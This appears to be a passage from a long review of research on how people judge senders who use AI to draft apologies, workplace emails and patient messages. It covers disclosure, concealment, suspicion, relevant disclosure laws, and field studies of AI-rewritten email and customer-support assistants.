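Some of the early evidence comes from *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023), which reports three studies in which people read about a conflict at work and the apology that followed. When the person apologising had chosen to use AI tools, participants found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive. Admitting the AI use did not help. But using only one of the three tools on offer did not have these effects. Glikson and Asscher suggest that light use leaves the final wording closer to what the person originally meant.

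The communication researcher Bingjie Liu and colleagues asked 208 people to imagine a situation such as suffering from burnout or quarrelling with a colleague, and to write to a fictional friend called Taylor, according to The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships*. Some learned that Taylor had used AI to write back. They thought Taylor had made less effort, according to Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023), and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure where they stood.

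Liu's 2023 study at Ohio State University, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, found no significant difference between help from AI and help from another person in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or how appropriate the help seemed. With only 208 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result fits the signaling account, since a ghostwriter saves the sender as much effort as a chatbot does.

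### A congratulatory email from the boss

In an early workplace study, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, Coman and Cardon asked 887 working adults to rate AI-generated messages. The ratings were generally favourable whether or not people knew that AI had generated them. That study mostly measured opinions of the text, while Cardon and Coman's *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025) examined opinions of the sender.

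Researchers surveyed 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States. Each read one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was the participant in some scenarios and their supervisor in others. The AI help ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt, and some participants could also see the prompt. USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* reports that the researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited.

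The table shows how people judged the supervisor. The authorship figures come from Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, and the others from the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

| Share of participants who thought that | Light AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% (prompt not shown) |
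| The supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40% to 52% |
| The email was professional | 95% | 69% to 73% |

Participants did not think heavy AI help made the email less effective, and sometimes rated it slightly more effective. Most also said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way, though many added that it suited reminders better than praise. In written comments, however, some called the supervisor lazy or dishonest, and others said a manager should be able to write a simple email without help. Cardon told Dolan that the biggest surprise was how strongly participants felt.

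Participants were much more lenient when the email was supposed to be their own, rating their use of AI about the same at every level of help. In the USC Marshall article, Cardon attributes this to people assuming that they would check their own email carefully but a manager wouldn't bother. People also tend to overestimate how much others rely on AI compared with themselves, according to Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*. That tendency can't fully explain the leniency here, since the highlighting showed how much AI had written in either case.

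This difference could arise without hypocrisy. Someone who imagines sending the email already knows whether they are pleased with the team, so they don't need the wording to judge their own sincerity. An employee has to infer the supervisor's feelings from the email, and AI-written passages are weak evidence of those feelings. But a bias in one's own favour would produce the same pattern, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

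There are two other reasons for caution about these figures. The lightest version involved some AI, so the study compares heavy help with light help rather than with none. The University of Florida also describes the emails as different versions of one message. If the wording changed along with the amount of AI, some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the label.

Cardon and Coman warn that people might react differently when a subordinate writes to a superior. Two newer experiments, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026, cover a similar case. Lee (2026) describes them in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies. The participants were mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24. In one experiment, 546 of them played an instructor who receives an apology from a student. In the other, 561 played a teacher who receives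 a thank-you letter. The message carried a clear sign that AI was involved, an ambiguous sign or no sign.

The apology and the thank-you letter both seemed less sincere when they carried a sign of AI, and clear signs lowered perceived sincerity more than ambiguous ones. The effect was medium to large by the standards of such experiments, and larger for the apology. So junior senders also seem less sincere when their messages show signs of AI, although neither experiment compared them directly with senior senders.

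The amount of AI help also matters outside the office. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) measured how readers' opinions changed when they learned what share of a text AI had written. The larger the share, the more their opinion of the author fell on every measure. When a text was meant for interacting with someone, readers found its author less trustworthy, likable and caring after the disclosure. One reader, told that AI had written 30% of a letter of encouragement, commented, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". Asking about the author both before and after the disclosure may have enlarged these changes, because readers can take the repeated questions as a sign that the disclosure ought to matter.

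### Thanks, apologies, brags and blame

All of the messages above were kind, so they can't show whether an AI label counts against the sender or only makes the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. Unkind messages can distinguish these explanations, because a boastful or accusing sender should seem even colder if the label counts against them, but less cold if it only weakens the evidence.

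Khadpe and colleagues tested this with 399 people in two studies. Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. Residents at a community meeting then either praised the event or criticised it harshly, and John sent a short text message that, depending on the version, thanked the participant, apologised, took the credit or blamed the participant. ChatGPT wrote all of the messages, but only half of the participants saw the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

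The first study used only the apology and blame messages. The researchers applied the formula described earlier to ratings from 119 participants to calculate how strongly each message pointed to a warm sender rather than a cold one. Scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the message points to neither.

Without a label, the apology averaged 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With a label, both averaged 0.50, so the average reader learned nothing about John's character from either message. The label clearly lowered the average for the apology, but the increase for the blame was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

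In the second study, 280 other people rated John on eight traits, such as kind, trustworthy and unfriendly. The researchers averaged the ratings into a warmth score from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with a label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

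John seemed less warm when a label said he had used AI to thank or apologise, but not when it said he had used AI to brag or blame. In those last two cases his warmth rose slightly, which could easily be chance. Without labels, the thanks and apologies made John seem 1.63 points warmer on average than the bragging and blaming did. With labels, the gap was 0.49 points, about 70% smaller.

The label also made John seem less competent, by about 0.6 points on a similar scale, and this effect did not clearly depend on which message he had sent. The participants' explanations fit these lower ratings. When asked why John had used AI, the 139 people who had seen a label gave 145 reasons, half of which were that he needed help finding the right words. Another 30 were that the topic was sensitive and 22 that he was short of time. Only 11 were that he was lazy, and 9 that he didn't really care about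 the recipient.

These readers were much more charitable than the employees who called their supervisors lazy and dishonest. People may expect less polished writing from a friend than from a manager, whose job includes writing to staff. John's label was also vaguer, mentioning only "parts" of the message, whereas Cardon and Coman highlighted every passage that AI had touched.

### Weaker evidence or a penalty

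Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label weakens what a message reveals about its sender's warmth but does not itself count against the sender. Their results rule out a general penalty as large as the one for thanks and apologies, but not a small penalty for all AI users. With about 35 people in each group, the result for brags is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of nearly 0.8, and the result for blame is almost as uncertain.

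The explanation also depends on what participants thought of John before reading the message, which the study didn't measure. If a label makes a message less informative, participants' opinion of him should stay closer to where it started. The four pairs of ratings fit this explanation almost perfectly if participants started at about 4.3 on the 7-point scale, but that seems low for someone the scenario describes as a friend. If they started higher, part of the drop in ratings for thanks and apologies was a penalty for using AI.

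As the earlier worked example showed, the signaling account allows for both outcomes, depending on who uses AI. John's labelled apology fell between a mark against him and mild evidence of caring, because it gave no evidence either way about whether he cared. That is only an average, and some readers may have held the AI help against him while others still gave him credit for apologising.

*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) describes a University of Michigan study, reported in December 2026, in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. This resembles John's case, in which a label hurt him only when he was being kind, but it concerns whether a message seems authentic, which is closer to sincerity than to warmth. A reader can doubt that a thank-you note is sincere without thinking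 its sender is cold.

The two findings may also have different causes. If an AI label weakens every message, an AI-written insult should be poorer evidence of hostility than one the sender wrote alone. The Michigan result suggests that the label may weaken hostile messages much less than kind ones. One plausible reason is that people often have something to gain by faking kindness, but seldom by faking hostility. AI also makes an insult easier to write, but sending it can still end a friendship, so it remains a credible sign of hostility.

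On that view, labelled blame should be almost as strong a sign of coldness as unlabelled blame. John's messages can't settle this, because his unlabelled brag and blame both scored 4.08, close to the middle of the scale. He hardly seemed cold without a label, so adding one could do little to make him seem less cold. Researchers would need much harsher messages and more participants to see whether AI help softens the impression.

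Suppose Ruth sends Martin an angry complaint with a label saying that AI helped. If the label weakens the effect of all messages, Martin might put some of the anger down to the software and think no worse of her, but he might also miss how annoyed she is. If hostile messages keep their full effect despite the label, he will take the anger as hers.

### Imagined senders and unmissable labels

John and Taylor are fictional, and the employees were judging an imaginary email. Their answers had no consequences and show how people expect to feel. Someone who says they would be less willing to forgive a colleague might forgive them anyway after seeing them at work the next day. Scenarios also make AI use stand out, because it may be the only unusual thing about the message, and participants can guess what the researchers are studying.

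Each participant in these scenarios also judged little more than a single message, and it's hard to know how repetition would change the results. Some people Cardon and Coman surveyed worried that repeated use of AI would make a workplace feel impersonal. But if every email from a manager carried a label saying AI helped, employees might stop noticing the label, or conclude that this is simply how the company writes.

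Shared history could also either soften or worsen a recipient's reaction to AI help. A real friend has years of other evidence that Taylor cares, so one message with AI help should change their opinion much less than a stranger's. But people expect more effort from friends, so a birthday message labelled as AI-assisted might hurt from a close friend but not from a dentist. Liu's participants had no memories of Taylor, so their answers can't show which effect is stronger.

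Real labels are probably easier to miss than experimental ones. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment on a short text about nutrition. A note that AI had written the text barely affected readers' ratings, but only about 42% of those shown the note reported that the text had mentioned a source. If only 42% of people noticed the label on John's apology, and noticing it lowered his score by the full 1.08 points, the average drop would be about 0.45 points. Most personal messages carry no label, and Zhu and Molnar found that people who aren't told about AI seldom take it into account.

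Keeping the wording the same and changing only the label also leaves out the main reason people use AI, which is to get a better message. A sender may have to choose between their own clumsy apology and a more graceful one that the recipient may learn was partly AI's work. The labelled apology could still be the better choice if the sender's own was bad enough. These experiments can't show how often that happens, since none of them compared a labelled AI draft with what the same sender would have written alone.

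Finally, none of the messages in these experiments was a refusal or a disagreement, though some were unkind, such as the brags and the blame. If Ruth's polite refusal carried an AI label, Martin might wonder whether she was as sorry as she sounded. These experiments did not test whether he would also doubt that she meant to refuse.

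## Experiments on disclosure, concealment and suspicion

Outside an experiment, Ruth's email carries no label saying whether AI drafted it. If AI did draft her refusal, she can tell Martin or keep quiet, and if she keeps quiet he may still find out. Researchers have tested all three outcomes. Senders who keep quiet lose almost no trust as long as nobody finds out, those who disclose their AI use lose some, and those exposed by someone else lose more.

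### Saying nothing

Zhu and Molnar studied what recipients assume when nobody mentions AI, in two experiments with about 1,300 American adults. In the first, in late 2024, 647 people imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to be their nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, but the recruitment notice and instructions didn't mention AI, to avoid prompting people to think about it.

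After participants read the email, the researchers told one group that Alex had written it alone. They told a second group that Alex had sent a chatbot's text unchanged, and a third that either could be true. They told the fourth group nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, friendliness, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, on which 0 is roughly the average across all participants.

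| What people knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | +0.39 |
| Alex or a chatbot could have written it | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as people who knew that Alex had written alone. Those who knew about the chatbot rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower, and one of them called Alex "lazy and insincere". The gap was so large partly because the AI label described an extreme case, in which Alex hadn't changed a word of the chatbot's text. Many real senders use AI only to polish something they wrote themselves.

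The scores also show roughly how suspicious the third group was. Rearranging Zhu and Molnar's formula for unsure readers, described earlier, gives the chance of AI use that their ratings imply:

chance of AI = (unsure − human) / (AI − human) = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

People who had just read about AI chatbots therefore judged Alex as if there were about a one-in-five chance that a chatbot had written the email, while people who got no reminder judged Alex as if there were no chance.

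Zhu and Molnar consider even a guess of one in five too trusting, because 46% of the same participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But 46% is the share of people who had done so at least once, and the share of messages involving a chatbot must be much lower. The average participant had used one on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and presumably wrote other messages unaided on those days. One in five is therefore a reasonable guess, although a long, polished email like Alex's is more likely than most to have had AI help. The group that got no reminder is better evidence that people are naive.

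People do expect others to use AI. Zoe Purcell and colleagues, whose two studies Setionago describes, asked 765 American adults how likely they and other people were to use AI tools that help with text, audio or video communication. Respondents put the likelihood at 71 out of 100 for others and 40 for themselves. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for a message to someone, but only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues. So people seem to know that AI use is common, but they expect less of it from those close to them and seldom think of it when they read a particular email.

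In *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, Dolan (2026) reports that Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new people. The new scenarios included a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. The results were the same. This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings. Lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy explained the whole penalty for AI use, as the signaling account would predict. But the same participants rated these qualities and judged the sender, so a low opinion of the sender could also have lowered the ratings.

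The researchers expected heavy AI users to be more suspicious, but they weren't. Molnar told Dolan that this puts people who can't or won't use AI at a disadvantage, because those who use it come across as more articulate without being penalized for it. Those users may tend to have higher incomes. In the first experiment, participants with household incomes over $100,000 had used a chatbot for messages on 2.8 of the previous 14 days, compared with 1.9 for those with incomes under $50,000, although the two groups used chatbots about equally overall.

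These experiments probably understate how often a close friend or colleague would notice AI drafting. The participants had never received an email from Alex before, so they couldn't notice a change from Alex's usual style, as Martin might with Ruth.

### Disclosing

In most experiments, the researchers add the AI labels. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) instead tested what happens when people disclose their own AI use. In all 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people in total, those who disclosed it were trusted less. Students trusted a professor who used AI for grading 16% less, and clients trusted graphic designers who used it 20% less (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Schilke told Ober that openness may earn some trust, but revealing something that reflects badly on you can lose more.

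People who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether they had chosen to disclose it or had been required to. Most of the published examples involve work products such as grades, designs and advertisements, though one is a job applicant's cover letter. They are therefore better evidence about professional trust than about how a friend would take an apology.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting in a proper and expected way. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they divided legitimacy into three perceptions. Typicality is whether the person is doing the job in the normal way, commitment is whether they are putting in effort and taking responsibility, and authenticity is whether the result reflects their own judgment and values. People raised all three concerns in written interviews. In an experiment and a replication,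 disclosure lowered all three ratings, and the lower ratings statistically explained the loss of trust.

Commitment is similar to effort in the signaling account, but typicality leads to a different prediction. If people distrust AI users because using AI is unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, but if the reason is that AI makes effort and care easy to fake, the penalty should last as long as recipients value effort.

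One of the 13 experiments helps to separate effort from typicality. Glessmer (2025) reports that students trusted a teacher who disclosed grading a test with AI less than one who had used a teaching assistant. An assistant saves the teacher at least as much work, so effort alone can't explain the difference. Typicality can explain it, because students are used to assistants who grade. It might also explain why Bingjie Liu's participants, described earlier, had similarly low opinions of Taylor whether the help came from a person or an AI, since friends don't usually get either kind of help with a personal message.

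Glessmer also quotes a finding that people trusted an AI system working alone more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that once a person and an AI have both worked on something, nobody can tell who is responsible for what.

### Wanting honesty and marking it down

People say they want others to disclose AI use. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), compared that wish with how people judge a sender. They showed 547 adults a text from someone called JT in favour of remote work, as either a work email or a social media post. They then told each participant that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine and present their thoughts, or that an AI tool had written it with no help from JT. Participants rated JT on scales from 1 to 7, and the table shows the averages. The last two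 columns come from questions such as whether JT "stands by what they believe in".

| How JT's text came about | Trust in JT: email | Trust in JT: post | JT stands by their beliefs: email | JT stands by their beliefs: post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.75 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 | 4.12 | 4.36 |

The same people rated the importance of disclosing AI use in general at 5.4 out of 7. They also predicted that disclosing AI help would not lower their opinion of a text, answering 4.2 on a scale where 4 meant no difference. But JT lost trust when AI was involved. Sahebi and colleagues call this contrast a disclosure paradox and warn that it rewards people for hiding AI use.

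The paradox is weaker than it sounds. The researchers, not JT, told readers about the AI use, so readers marked JT down for using AI rather than for admitting it. The general question also asked about AI help, not about text written by AI alone. When JT had AI help with a work email, JT's trust rating fell by only 0.15 points, which could be chance. People therefore predicted their own reactions almost correctly for work email but wrongly for social media.

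JT's text also takes a position, so it is closer to Ruth's refusal than an apology or a thank-you note would be. Readers thought JT believed in remote work almost as firmly when AI had helped with the wording as when it hadn't, and they didn't see JT as any more swayed by other people's opinions. They doubted JT's belief more when AI had written everything, although one participant insisted that using AI "doesn't diminish that belief in any way". If Ruth told Martin that AI had helped with the wording, he would probably still believe she meant to refuse.

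Studies by Purcell and colleagues suggest why people get so little credit for disclosing AI use. When 477 British adults rated open and secret AI use side by side, they found open use clearly more acceptable, at 3.41 out of 5 against 2.72. In the American study, each person saw only one kind, and the gap shrank to 56.9 against 53.6 out of 100, which could be chance. A recipient is in the same position as the Americans. When Martin reads an email from Ruth with a disclosure in it, nothing prompts him to compare her with someone who kept quiet. This is only a possible explanation, because the data date from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and concern general attitudes to AI tools.

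### When the AI's message is better

A better message can still be beneficial when its label lowers trust in the sender. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* by varying the text and the label separately. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. Each read up to three imaginary exchanges with a doctor, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors then lightly edited. Each reply was labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by AI, or left unlabeled, and the labels were sometimes false.

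Patients preferred the AI's replies whatever the label. On a five-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the reply, so the two effects can be added. An AI reply labelled as AI would then score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's reply labelled as the doctor's.

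The experiments with friends and bosses lack this comparison, which favours sending the AI's version with a label. But patients mainly want information from a doctor, and the AI's replies were longer and more detailed. A graceful apology gives the recipient less practical benefit to offset the label. The panel members were also volunteers, mostly with college degrees, answering questions about imaginary health problems.

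Patients rated unlabelled replies about the same as replies labelled human. Cavalier and colleagues take this to mean that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise, which fits Zhu and Molnar's results.

### Wording, amount of help and attitudes to AI

Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when people who disclosed using AI added that they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their patients to rank five disclosure statements. The most popular, the first choice of 33%, was that Dr. T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools". This wording names the doctor as the author and doesn't mention AI. Patients may like it partly because it tells them so little, and the researchers didn't test whether it reduced trust in the doctor less than a plainer statement would.

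The proofreading result seems to conflict with evidence that light AI help does little harm. JT's AI-assisted work email lost almost no trust, and Glikson and Asscher found no clear penalty for an apology when the sender had used only one of several AI tools. The difference may depend on who describes the help, though nobody has tested this directly. Participants in those two studies learned the extent of the help from the researchers, who had no reason to play it down. Recipients may not believe a sender who says "I only used it for proofreading" because the sender has a motive to understate the help.

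*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* provides the best evidence that the disclosed amount of AI help matters in itself. All 18 texts were AI-written, but the 261 participants in Japan didn't know that. The researchers randomly chose what share of each text to attribute to AI and which sentences to highlight as AI's work. The fall in ratings as that share rose, described earlier, therefore came from the label, not the writing.

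People who know or like AI are more forgiving of its use. In the same study, participants with more skill in using and recognising AI were more tolerant of its use, and some appreciated it. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who viewed technology favourably and thought AI was accurate. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised known AI use slightly less than people who rarely or never used it.

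These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so people who like AI may also differ in other ways. Still, the differences are small, which suggests the penalty will not fade soon. If people objected mainly because AI was unfamiliar, those who use it every other day should hardly object, but Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among frequent users. Zhu and Molnar also found the penalty undiminished after seven months, though that is too short a time to show much. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that it remains unclear whether the penalty will last.

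### Being found out

Concealing AI use is riskier than it appears in experiments where no one discovers it. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, people were trusted less when a third party exposed their AI use, for example by running the text through an AI detector, than when they disclosed it themselves.

Whether this deters concealment depends on the odds. If only Martin's opinion matters to Ruth, keeping quiet is the better bet whenever

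chance of exposure < (trust lost by disclosing) / (trust lost by exposure)

Suppose Ruth would lose 10 points of trust by disclosing and 15 if she were exposed. The numbers are made up, but exposure does reduce trust more than disclosure. With these numbers, she would lose less trust on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure were above two in three. If the chance were only one in ten, exposure would have to lose her more than ten times as much trust as disclosure to deter her. Because recipients rarely suspect anything, senders have an incentive to keep quiet, as Sahebi and colleagues feared. Ruth might still disclose because she thinks Martin deserves to know.

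The experiments all concern a single encounter, so they probably make concealment look safer than it is between colleagues or friends, who may write to each other for years. If each AI-drafted email carried a 2% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in 50 emails would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). One exposure might also make the recipient doubt emails they had already accepted.

Some concealment is also accidental. In an experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 people came up with ideas and developed them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were less likely to remember correctly where an idea or text had come from if they had used AI. Someone who tells a friend "I wrote that myself" may therefore be mistaken, and a friend who later found out that AI had helped could not easily tell whether it was a mistake or a lie.

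### Suspicion without proof

Recipients can also suspect AI use when nobody has disclosed or exposed it. The first evidence came from Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues (2019), who ran three experiments on Airbnb host profiles. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they believed AI had written, but only when they thought the set mixed AI-written and human-written profiles. The researchers called this the replicant effect. A plausible reason is that AI use reveals nothing about a particular host if every host uses it, but in a mixed set it distinguishes the hosts who didn't write their own profiles.

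Most people's inboxes now mix human-written and AI-written messages, so the replicant effect should make distrust widespread. Zhu and Molnar didn't find this, apparently because people don't think about AI when they read an ordinary message. Just reminding people that Alex might have used a chatbot lowered their impression of Alex by half a standard deviation.

Cao and Li found that reminding people about AI can also make them more suspicious of a later message that shows no sign of it, which they call the sequential replicant effect. In the two experiments mentioned earlier, mostly Chinese students judged an apology or a thank-you letter. According to Lee, the reminder was a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation, which some participants watched first. More suspicious participants tended to rate the message as less sincere and, in the thank-you experiment, to be less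 willing to return the kindness.

The evidence that the video raised suspicion is stronger than the evidence that suspicion made messages seem less sincere, because a message that seems insincere for other reasons can also make a reader suspect AI. A video just before the task is also a stronger reminder of AI than most people get before opening an email. But if news stories or one obviously AI-written message have a similar effect, readers will be more suspicious of the next message they get, even if its writer has never used AI.

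People who write everything themselves have also come under suspicion. Molnar told Dolan that some university instructors have become overzealous in looking for AI, and he pointed to the growing number of lawsuits over students whom colleges failed or expelled on suspicion of using it. Detectors don't solve this, because one that wrongly flags 2% of human writing would flag 20 out of every 1,000 students who wrote their own essays. If the college treats the flag as proof, those students lose as much trust as someone whose AI use was discovered.

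There is much less evidence about who gets wrongly suspected in everyday correspondence. Readers are poor judges of AI use, and in the smart-reply experiment their guesses were only weakly linked to actual use. Zhu and Molnar inferred that suspicion after a reminder ranged from 14% for the cover letter to 24% for the nanny's application, a surprising order since job applicants have an obvious reason to use AI. Because every sender was called Alex and every text came from ChatGPT, the experiments can't show whether recipients are quicker to suspect, for example, people who write formally or in a second language. Molnar and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes or a bad experience with AI use makes people more vigilant.

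### What the law requires

Few legal rules on disclosure apply to messages between individuals. The White House's AI Bill of Rights, non-binding guidelines from 2022, states that people should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to decisions that affect them. Cavalier and colleagues cite it in arguing that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, even if telling them makes them slightly less satisfied.

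California turned part of that idea into law in 2024 with Assembly Bill 3030. Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice saying so and explain how to reach a human. The notice is not required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so a doctor who checks an AI draft before sending it, as in the Duke survey, can leave the notice out.

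The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. As adopted in 2024, Article 50 requires the makers of AI systems to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI. Makers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, unless the tool only does standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

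None of this requires Ruth to tell Martin that AI drafted her email. A machine-readable mark would help him only if it was still in the email and his software checked for it. If an agent answered him without her involvement, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI might apply, but it would fall mainly on the company that made the agent.

The decision about disclosure therefore falls to employers, universities and the people writing. Schilke and Reimann write that there is no agreement on whether organisations should make disclosure compulsory or voluntary. They recommend making AI use normal and legitimate at work, so that people lose less trust by admitting it. This should help if people penalise AI users because using AI is unusual. It would help less with a manager's congratulations or a colleague's apology, where the recipient wants to know that the sender made an effort.

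## Field studies of email, customer service and patient messages

Field studies examine real messages that people send at work, unlike most of the experiments described so far. Researchers have run them on office email, customer support chats and doctors' replies to patients.

### Office email in two tones

*Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) covers 16,880 work emails that 121 employees at six companies sent over three weeks. Each employee wrote some emails unaided and had GPT-5 rewrite others in a playful tone and the rest in a professional tone.

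According to *מייל של בוט, שנפתח על ידי בוט, שנענה על ידי בוט* (Harel, 2026), a Hebrew magazine interview with Lazebnik, the companies were in Israel, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine, in fields such as software and medical devices. GPT-5 could change only style and tone, not facts, names, dates or requests. Its playful emails imitated pirates or medieval theatre, so "Hi" could become "Ahoy" and "tomorrow morning" could become "when the sun rises". Its professional emails were formal, clear and brief.

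The study was a crossover trial, in which every participant goes through every condition. The researchers could therefore compare each person's playful emails with that person's own unaided ones, so it didn't matter if some participants were friendlier than others or wrote to people who answered more often. They also randomized the order of the conditions. If everyone had sent their playful emails in the last week, a public holiday that week could have looked like an effect of tone. The main remaining risk is that one condition affects the next, since a client who got a playful email one week may read the next week's formal email differently.

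Playful rewriting made the emails slightly more positive, by 0.068 points, and professional rewriting made them slightly less positive, by 0.041. Neither detectably changed how many emails recipients opened or answered, or how quickly they responded.

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik then compared the positivity of emails from the same sender, regardless of condition. One extra point of positivity was associated with 2.05 times the odds that the recipient opened the email and 3.32 times the odds of a reply. Recipients opened about 50% of the most negative emails and answered 14%, compared with 67% and 33% for the most positive.

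The researchers conclude that AI rewriting changes an email's tone, which then changes what the recipient does. Random assignment supports the first step but not the second, since emails are often cheerful because of what they are about. If Ruth thanks Martin and suggests lunch, he will probably answer. If she tells him that his expenses claim is late, he may not, however she words it. The link between tone and whether people open an email is especially doubtful, because they make that decision when they can see little more than the sender's name and the subject line.

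Even if tone caused the whole difference, a playful rewrite would raise the reply rate only slightly. A rise of 0.068 points multiplies the odds of a reply by 3.32^0.068, or about 1.085. If 20% of unaided emails got a reply, 21.3% of playful ones would. With about 5,600 emails in each condition, the reply rates could differ by 1.5 percentage points by chance, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of this size.

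Lazebnik told Harel that he got the idea from answering his own email in a medieval style for fun, which seemed to bring quicker and warmer replies. He also argued that asking AI for a professional tone can make people less willing to respond, because they feel that nobody wrote the email for them. That may be true, but in the trial the professional emails got about as many replies as the others.

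The result for tone is better supported. AI help made people's writing sound friendlier in the study by Röttger and colleagues, but in this study, asking for a professional tone made emails cooler. The effect depended on what the AI was asked for, as it did with the direct and deferential drafts that Sakai and colleagues supplied.

### Support agents and their customers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most of the agents were in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. Some agents received an AI assistant, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It used GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, and its developer had trained it to imitate the company's best agents and to favour replies that expressed empathy. Its suggestions, such as "Happy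 to help you get this fixed asap", appeared only to the agent, who could send, edit or ignore them.

The company could train only a few agents at a time, so they got the assistant in different months. The researchers used this to separate its effect from everything else that was changing:

effect = (change among agents who got the assistant) − (change over the same months among agents without it)

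Software scored the customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). With the assistant, the average immediately rose by 0.18, about half a standard deviation, and stayed up. The share of chats in which customers asked for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6%. Their answers to a satisfaction survey did not change.

The positivity score of the agents' own messages rose by only 0.02, so it is unlikely that customers were simply returning a friendlier tone, as people seemed to do in the first smart-reply experiment. But the agents' scores were already very high, which left little room for a rise, and a positivity score can miss empathy in messages that are kind but not cheerful, such as "I'm sorry this has taken up your whole morning."

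Customers may also have been in a better mood for other reasons. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, and customers have less reason to be angry when their problems are solved sooner. The agents' English also read as more fluent, especially in the Philippines, which might have made some customers trust them more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate how much each agent sounded like a native speaker of American English. They mention that Filipino agents often wish customers "a blessed day", which is correct English but uncommon in the United States. A higher score could therefore mean that agents wrote more clearly, or that they had dropped their own habits of speech, as Indian writers did in the autocomplete experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

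Agents also began to write more like each other. The researchers measured how similar in meaning the most and least skilled agents' messages were, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the assistant and stayed flat among those without it. The less skilled agents' writing changed most. This evidence is only suggestive, since the customers' topics may have changed too.

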